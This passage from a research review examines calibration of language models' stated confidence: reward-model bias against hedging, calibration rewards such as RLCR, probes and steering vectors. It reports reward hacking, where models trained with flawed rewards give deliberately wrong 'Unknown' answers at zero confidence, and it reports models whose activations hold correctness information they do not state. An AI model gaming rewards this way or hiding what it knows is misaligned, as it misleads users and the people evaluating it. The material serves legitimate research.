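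A DPO version of the repair had a stronger effect on discrimination. It adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the DPO loss, using the language model's own implicit reward. This trains the model directly on which rating to write after which response. AUROC was higher than for the original DPO models in all 24 comparisons. For Mistral 7B on SciQ, it rose from 0.58 to 0.72 without reasoning and from 0.58 to 0.76 with it. The DPO models could therefore learn to give more informative ratings from preference data alone. But those data included mathematics problems where the preferred response was often correct, so the training may have taught the models something new about which answers are likely to be wrong.

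### Human raters and hedged language

If preference data contain almost no numerical ratings, reward models must learn to prefer confident answers from something else. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) point to how people judge expressions of doubt. They distinguish between strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and plain statements with neither.

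In OpenAI's GPT-3 series, the base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, but the model after RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 base and chat models showed the same reversal. On questions about capital cities, an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to strengtheners and −1.86 to weakeners. The reward was highest for answers that didn't mention confidence, which is somewhat different from a preference for high numerical confidence.

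The preference datasets behind that reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, people preferred weakeners 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but do not particularly favor certainty.

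The correlation between hedging and rejection may not reflect a bias against hedging. People and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, so hedged answers are probably wrong more often, and a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject them more often. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare answers of equal accuracy. One of their four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the preferences may not have come from people. Still, a reward model trained on such data could learn to penalise hedging itself, even where it is appropriate.

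Dropping hedges also affects whether users rely on a model's answers. In an experiment where participants chose whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, nearly 90% relied on plain statements, about as many as relied on statements that expressed certainty. A model that stops writing "I'm not sure" therefore sounds confident to its users even if it never claims to be certain.

### Recent reward models

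The bias against hedging persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They used questions with known answers, which avoids confusing "rejected" with "incorrect". For each question, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

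All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer also made them more likely to rank a direct wrong answer above it, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. These results are stronger evidence of bias than those from the RewardBench test because the wrong answers were definitely wrong and the hedges were in ordinary language.

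Results for explicit confidence are more mixed. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and checked which version earned the highest reward. They correlated this with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, 0.27 and 0.18 for two others, and close to zero for the remaining two. Three of the recent models thus tended to favour higher confidence on questions they could answer themselves, rather than always preferring "high".

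Fein and colleagues also found that they could reduce the bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's final-layer activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed this direction from each activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p .$$

After the change, every reward model preferred the direct version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. So the reward models already contained information about their own reliability, but the penalty on hedging had masked it. This resembles the reporting explanation, but applies to the reward model rather than the language model it trains.

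A language model doesn't always pick up the bias of the reward model used to train it. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, which is one of the five that penalise hedges. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. After 600 steps, stated confidence, its AUROC and accuracy on TriviaQA were about the same as before training. The starting model was already a finished chat model, so earlier preference tuning may have done most of the damage to its calibration. But its average stated confidence was 0.80, which left plenty of room for an increase.

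Stated confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 56% to 41% and AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. If so, a reward model's tendency to score hedged answers lower may have little effect until another change to the reward also discourages hedging. The experiment covers one small language model and one reward model, and the drop in accuracy suggests that the penalty did more than change how the language model expresses doubt.

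## Training with rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model with rewards for stating accurate confidence. Several groups have done this, and their models' stated confidence came much closer to how often the models were right. These results are less clear evidence of what caused the original overconfidence, since training can correct it without acting on the cause.

### Why it pays to state 70%

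Suppose a model receives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and must also state a confidence $q$. If its answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p$, whatever the value of $q$. The reward favors neither low nor high confidence, so training can change the stated confidence only as a side effect.

A proper scoring rule makes the number matter, as log loss does for token probabilities in pretraining. With the Brier score, the average penalty is

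$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it vanishes when $q = p$. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty for stating 0.7 is 0.21. The average penalty for stating 1.0 is 0.30, because the penalty is 0 on 70% of the questions and 1 on the other 30%. The squared penalty is therefore lowest on average when the model states the true chance, whereas PPO-C's linear adjustment always gave the highest reward at one end of the scale.

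Used alone, the Brier penalty has a loophole. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence costs nothing, which is better than paying 0.21 for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore keep the point for a right answer and subtract the penalty from it. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $o = 1$ for a right answer and $o = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward and its average are

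$$R = o - (q - o)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,R = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

An answer with probability $p$ of being right can earn an average reward of at most $p^2$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true chance of being right. If "Ngerulmud" has a 60% chance of being right and "Koror" 30%, honest confidence earns an average of 0.36 with the first, 0.09 with the second and 0 with a deliberately wrong answer.

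If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, a model could again earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

### Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The copy trained with RLCR wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained a second copy with only the correctness reward.

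The table gives ECE, then AUROC. The last column averages results over six datasets that the model did not train on, covering factual questions, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 40% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
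| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63% | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.60 |
| Separate 7B classifier reading that model's output | 63% | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a constant confidence of 62%, so its confidence scores also carried some information about individual answers. In a similar experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and both models solved about 73% of the test problems.

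Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but their evidence is mixed. Average confidence, again estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, rose from about 93% for the base model to 100% after training on correctness alone. But ECE on HotpotQA fell, because accuracy rose by 23 points. The two versions were also prompted for their confidence differently, which could explain some of the seven-point difference in confidence. For Qwen3 8B, ECE barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.36.

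The overconfidence was therefore mostly present before any reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the correctness reward's main fault is that it doesn't correct the existing tendency to state high confidence. This differs from RLHF, where biased reward models actively reward high stated confidence.

### Loopholes and leanings

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. Their result can be understood through a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

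Stating a confidence of $c$ amounts to entering many such quizzes at once, answering those whose threshold $t$ is below $c$ and declining the rest. A model that states 100% when its chance of being right is 70% also answers the quizzes with thresholds between 70% and 100%, where it loses points on average. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward without a loophole is a weighted sum of these quizzes, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the amount for wrong answers can't be the larger. RLCR's reward gives the quiz with threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$.

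To test a reward with a loophole, they doubled the Brier term, which makes the best average reward for an honest attempt $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so on hard questions a deliberate mistake with zero confidence gets a higher average reward, namely zero. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages. Compared with the correctness reward, the doubled term reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. A log-loss term reduced accuracy to 20% on the easiest and 2% on the hardest. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

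To give up mainly on hard questions, a model needs some way of recognising them, although here it could often have noticed that a passage was missing. The loophole also didn't always reduce accuracy. With the doubled term, accuracy stayed the same on one mathematics dataset but fell to almost zero on another. Damani and colleagues likewise saw no collapse with log loss on HotpotQA, where accuracy was still 59.5%. A model can exploit the loophole only if it happens to produce a deliberate non-answer with very low confidence during training, which may explain why accuracy didn't collapse in some runs.

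Even when a model earns the most reward on average by stating its true chance of being correct, the reward can penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Giving more weight to high thresholds increases the penalty for overconfidence, and giving more weight to low thresholds reduces it. The table applies some of Tan and colleagues' formulas to an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and shows how much average reward the model loses by stating 90% or 50% instead.

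| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Underconfidence-4" | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

With every reward except the first, stating exactly 70% is the single best choice, so a perfect optimiser would be calibrated with any of them. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the remaining errors tended to follow the shape of the reward. Across three small models and several datasets, overconfidence generally decreased from the top of this list to the bottom. The exception was Qwen3 4B on one mathematics dataset, where many replies had an invalid format. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, although that reward does not depend on the stated number.

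### When a model almost always states high confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes sometimes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the models stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

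They show why this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of writing confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient on that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the model writes "95%" in 99% of its replies and "30%" in the other 1%. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for "95%" and 0.21 for "30%", a difference of 0.42, so the gradient towards "30%" is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.42 = 0.004$. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.42 = 0.11$, about 25 times as large. With eight replies per question, as in Wang and colleagues' training runs, the chance that none contains "30%" is 92%.

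A comparison by Damani and colleagues fits this account. They took the model already trained on correctness, which stated nearly 100% confidence every time, and trained only its analysis and confidence with the Brier score. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, no better than always stating the average accuracy. The model had learned roughly how often it was right but very little about which answers were right. For their work on selective prediction, Luo and colleagues propose a reward aimed at telling right answers from wrong ones. Right answers earn a bonus and wrong ones incur a penalty, and both grow with the answer's confidence rank in the training batch. This rewards a good ranking whether or not the confidence values are calibrated.

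Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and compute the share $s$ that are right. Each reply then gets a new confidence of

$$c^* = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,o.$$

If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the confidence target is 70% for correct replies and 20% for incorrect ones, which averages to 40% ($0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$). The training set contains equal numbers of replies for every confidence value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all replies, but it learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it does not imitate mistakes.

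The table gives ECE and AUROC for Qwen3 8B. All training used mathematics problems. The general benchmarks cover factual questions, reading comprehension and logical reasoning.

| Training | Eight mathematics benchmarks | Eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0.344 / 0.719 | 0.469 / 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 / 0.732 | 0.515 / 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 / 0.799 | 0.255 / 0.612 |
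| RLCR | 0.145 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC with four other confidence rewards. But RLCR worked fairly well without it, so the narrow range of starting values hinders training without preventing it entirely. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC fell during ordinary RLCR training, which seems to conflict with the rise from 0.719 to 0.824 in the table. The discrepancy probably arises because their algorithm discards questions on which all eight replies are right or all are wrong. The remaining questions are more alike in difficulty, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

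On the general benchmarks, CalibSFT increased the effective number of different confidence values that the RLCR model used from 7 to 73, but the values became only slightly more informative, with AUROC rising by 0.02. CalibSFT can also overcorrect when used alone. On GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, its ECE was 0.31, probably because the balanced training set had taught it to state middling confidence too often. RLCR then reduced the ECE to 0.03.

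### Ten samples distilled into one number

Supervised training fails when it lacks examples of low confidence. Cacioli preregistered an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflects how often its sampled answers are right. For each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Cacioli counted how many of ten sampled answers were right and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

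That filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all the examples of low confidence. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write "95%" regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new questions and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The project should have stopped at that point under the preregistered rules.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so practice in writing a confidence line can't explain the gain. But the new model almost always wrote either "5%" or "95%". Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time, so both numbers were too extreme. Accuracy again dropped to 50%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence in them.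 The successful version was exploratory and used one small model and one training run.

Computing the targets requires an answer key, so they also contain more information than agreement between samples. If all ten samples say "Koror", they agree perfectly, but none is correct and the target is 5%. The use of an answer key also explains why the ten-sample count itself had an AUROC of 0.999, which agreement alone would be unlikely to approach. The experiment therefore resembles training on correctness labels more than passing on something the model could have worked out by comparing its own samples.

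On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy appeared to rise from 54% to 77%, which is hard to believe after a few passes through trivia questions. The model's answer format had changed, and Cacioli had to use a different parser for each version. Only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 replies contained a readable answer, so the control provides little evidence about MMLU.

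### An existing signal or a new estimate

All this training uses answer keys, so if a model's stated confidence is accurate afterwards, training may have connected it to information the model already had about its reliability, or taught the model a new way to estimate how hard a question is. Only the first possibility would support the reporting explanation.

Some of the information clearly existed beforehand. After training on correctness alone, Qwen2.5's stated confidence on HotpotQA was at chance level, but the probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR's stated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.69, so RLCR didn't need to create new information to reach that level. For Gemma 3 4B, probes on the untrained model had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. This range includes the 0.774 that the model's stated confidence reached after training.

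Mathematics is a less clear case. The answer-token probabilities of the correctness-only model had an AUROC of just 0.52, because the reasoning had usually settled the answer before the model wrote it out. RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.67, but a separate classifier reached 0.78 after being trained on correctness labels to read the problem and the written solution. This text evidently contains much of the evidence about whether a solution is right, so a model could learn to state accurate confidence without using any internal signal of its own uncertainty.

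Testing on new tasks helps separate the two explanations, because an estimate based on quirks of the training questions should fail elsewhere. The classifier trained on HotpotQA output dropped from 0.66 to 0.58 on the six other datasets, while RLCR's stated confidence stayed at 0.68. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the same network solves the problem and judges the solution, so the judgement can draw on the representations behind the answer. They also suggest that the written reasoning about uncertainty may help, or that confidence may transfer better because it has to keep adapting as the model improves during reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show which of these explains the difference, because the classifier differs from RLCR in all three respects.

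Wang and colleagues' results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, suggest more clearly that the model already had a signal of what it knew before training. Practice on mathematics problems can hardly teach a model which of these facts it knows. Before training, Qwen3's stated confidence on PopQA already had an AUROC of 0.75, although it was right only 21% of the time and its ECE was 0.64. After CalibSFT and RLCR, AUROC was 0.77 and ECE was 0.32. Training had mainly lowered the stated confidence, with little effect on how it ranked the answers. The remaining calibration error shows that even this adjustment transferred only partly to PopQA.

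CalibSFT alone behaved more like a new estimate, improving the ranking of answers in mathematics but worsening it on the general benchmarks, where AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. What the model learns seems to depend on the training targets. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues used one right and one wrong reply to each question. When both replies shared the question's success rate as their target, the model could learn only how hard questions were, and AUROC on the general benchmarks was 0.572. With the usual mixture of success rate and correctness, it was 0.678, a little above the released model. Targets that distinguish between replies to the same question apparently lead the model to use evidence that carries over to other subjects.

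One comparison bears on whether preference tuning removes information, though the experiments weren't designed to test this. Damani and colleagues also applied RLCR to OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which had already gone through DPO. On the six datasets outside its training, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.65 and its ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The Qwen2.5 base model, which had no preference tuning, ended up with an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.21. If preference tuning had destroyed most of the information that RLCR uses, OLMo should have ended up much further behind, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this evidence is only suggestive.

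## What hidden activations reveal about correctness

When training makes a model's stated confidence accurate, the training itself may have supplied the information about which answers are right. A probe avoids part of this problem because it reads the model's activations without changing its weights. If preference tuning only changed how a model expresses its uncertainty, a probe should separate right answers from wrong ones equally well before and after tuning.

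### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe computes its confidence $c_i$ from the activations $h_i$ that a researcher records at one layer and one token of question $i$. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ by minimising the log loss over $n$ questions, where the outcome $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[o_i\log c_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-c_i)\big], \qquad c_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b).$$

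In Llama 3.1 8B, $h_i$ has 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on a few thousand questions could fit every outcome by coincidence. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, choose the layer and the size of the penalty on a second set of questions, and report results on a third. As a control, they can shuffle the outcomes before training. The probe should then do no better than chance on new questions.

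The loss also makes a probe calibrated almost automatically. Without a penalty on $b$, setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\sum_i (c_i - o_i) = 0$, so the probe's average confidence equals the model's accuracy on the training questions. If the activations contained no information about correctness, the best probe would output that accuracy for every question. Its calibration error would be near zero and its AUROC would be 0.5, like Model A in the ten-answer example. AUROC is therefore the better measure of how much information about correctness the activations contain.

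### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor, P(IK), of whether a model knows the answer to a question. They gave each base model a value head, an extra output layer that produces a single number, and sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so training with log loss pushed P(IK) towards two thirds.

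P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions but mostly too low on other tasks. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

| Test questions | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
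| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination can transfer to a new task without calibration. When trained only on trivia, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as when the training also included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get.

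P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although training had used only questions without accompanying text.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data to test whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or just the difficulty of a question. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

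They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. A classifier for B's successes reached an AUROC of 0.872 when trained from B and 0.846 when trained from A. For A's successes, the AUROC was 0.863 from either model. Most of what P(IK) measures is therefore available from a different model of similar ability.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) by fine-tuning the whole network along with the value head, so it isn't strictly a probe. Later probes on frozen models perform about as well. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.868 for logistic regression on hidden states when the training and test questions come from the same dataset.

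Probes still transfer poorly to other datasets, at least when they have little training data. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen3 8B was trained on 128 biography questions. It had an AUROC of 0.72 on new biography questions, compared with 0.54 for an "energy" score that needs no training. On eight other datasets, the energy score did better, averaging 0.68 to the probe's 0.61. Much of what such a probe learns must be specific to its training questions.

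### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares what a model's activations reveal about its accuracy and about the confidence it will state. Its analysis of the activation directions for accuracy and stated confidence uses the base model Qwen2.5 7B.

They had the model answer each question 50 times and counted how often it was right. They then trained a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, which didn't mention confidence. At layer 21, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. Right and wrong answers differed by 1.88 standard deviations along the direction the regression learned, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups were normally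 distributed with equal spread.

That is a strong signal for a base model, but the probe uses only the question, so some of its success may come from detecting hard problems.

A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when the prompt asked only for a rating. It explained 85% of the variance on test questions, compared with 55% for the accuracy probe. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

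Orthogonal directions can still carry the same information. If two entries of $h$ are always equal, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular but give identical readings. To check for this overlap, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance, depending on the layer, so the two signals seem largely separate.

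We would expect this separation in a model whose stated confidence hardly depends on its accuracy. It also fits the finding that base models are already poor at stating their confidence as a percentage. Because the separation appears before any post-training, preference tuning can't have caused it.

Miao and Ungar then compared the two signals under different prompts, now defining each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity between the directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a problem as confidence.

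This explanation is doubtful. In the prompt Miao and Ungar give for the combined task, the model has to state its rating before its solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At most, the model was preparing to solve the problem. A more direct test would be to check whether its stated confidence was higher on problems it got wrong.

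### Steering the stated number

To test whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes, Miao and Ungar added it to the activations during generation:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\hat v .$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector, scaled to the typical size of an activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. To build the vector, they asked the model for its confidence on each question using eleven versions of the prompt, including one that told the model it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over all questions.

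This method controls for the question, but the high and low ratings came from different instructions. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound confident or cautious more than it represents the model's own assessment.

The table shows average stated confidence. The base models rated their confidence on MATH problems without solving them, and the instruct models received vectors from their base versions.

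| Model | Version | $\alpha = -0.75$ | No steering | $\alpha = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 11% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 29% | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruct | 39% | 88% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 38% | 63% | 90% |

The vectors also worked on other subjects, though to different degrees. With a vector from MATH, Llama's base model moved from 6% to 77% on TriviaQA between the two extremes, but Qwen's moved only from 53% to 64%.

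Miao and Ungar infer from the instruct results that tuned models may be overconfident because they fail to read out a signal of correctness that is still present. However, the researchers transferred the vector for stated confidence. The transfer's success shows that tuning preserves a way to raise or lower the stated number, whether or not the answer is right. To show that information about accuracy survives, they would have had to transfer the accuracy probe.

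Their correction method combines the two signals. The accuracy probe first estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem. Isotonic regression then calibrates this estimate by fitting a rising curve to held-out results. Finally, the method looks up the steering strength at which the model's average stated confidence matches the calibrated estimate. If the estimate is 40% and the model states 40% on average at $\alpha = -0.5$, the method uses $-0.5$. The model states its confidence and solves the problem in separate runs, because steering it while it did both reduced accuracy.

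On MATH, this steering reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare the average of 50 stated ratings with accuracy over 50 solutions, so they describe confidence for a question, not for a single answer. All three models appear to be base models. Steering adds no information to the probe's estimate, which a program could display directly, so the improvement mainly confirms that the probe works.

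### Forecasts and the probes behind them

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested probes on tuned models that predict news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is Qwen3 8B with further reinforcement learning for forecasting. It reads a question, usually with several news articles, then reasons and states a probability that its answer is correct. The probe combines activations across the prompt and the reasoning.

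They also trained probes on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models themselves.

| Model | Stated confidence, ECE / AUROC | Probe, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 / 0.758 | 0.044 / 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 / 0.669 | 0.054 / 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 / 0.691 | 0.102 / 0.783 |

For the forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated probabilities did. The model was overconfident mainly when it stated high probabilities. For example, answers it rated 93% likely to be right were right 70% of the time. Since the probe learned from labelled outcomes, a correction curve fitted to the stated probabilities on the same labels might have worked just as well.

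In the same paper, Sarfati and colleagues make such a comparison for mathematics, using a Qwen3 8B model they trained with a method that rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. On competition problems, isotonic regression on the model's stated confidence gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. But the probe ranked answers better than the best alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

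But training on labels doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions. Some of the forecasting probes used attention to combine activations, and these were persistently overconfident despite having the same loss. The probe in the table stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on two sets of questions from other news sources, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on one and 0.140 against 0.178 on the other.

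The GLM results are better evidence of information that the models did not state, because the probes also had higher AUROC. Part of that advantage may have come from answers or probabilities that the models drafted in their reasoning. After Sarfati and colleagues excluded such cases, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.15. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

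Question difficulty could still explain much of the signal. A probe using only activations from the forecaster's prompt, which are the same for all the model's answers to a question, had an AUROC of about 0.76. One cue is whether the articles contain the answer. The forecaster was right about 90% of the time when they did and 30% when they didn't. If one question in ten has such an article, this cue alone gives an AUROC of about 0.62. The probe must have used other cues too, but they may not have concerned the model's own knowledge.

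### Comparing probes with output probabilities

A probe is most useful for separating the reporting and loss explanations when it finds information that the model's output probabilities lack. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), the benefit of adding hidden activations varied greatly between four tuned models. The table compares the AUROC of the highest output probability alone with that of a predictor that also uses hidden activations.

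| Model | Output probability | With hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |

For Llama and Ministral, the activations added almost nothing, so the output already contained nearly everything a linear probe could find. For Qwen3, they added a great deal. Its output probabilities ranked answers much less well than Llama's, but a probe on its activations ranked them slightly better. Without a base version for comparison, this gap between Qwen3's output and activations can't be attributed to tuning, but it matches what the reporting explanation predicts.

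### Knowledge and truthfulness after tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with versions that had only instruction tuning and with fully tuned versions.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false one, replaced a single activation with its saved counterpart, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token showed where the relevant information is located.

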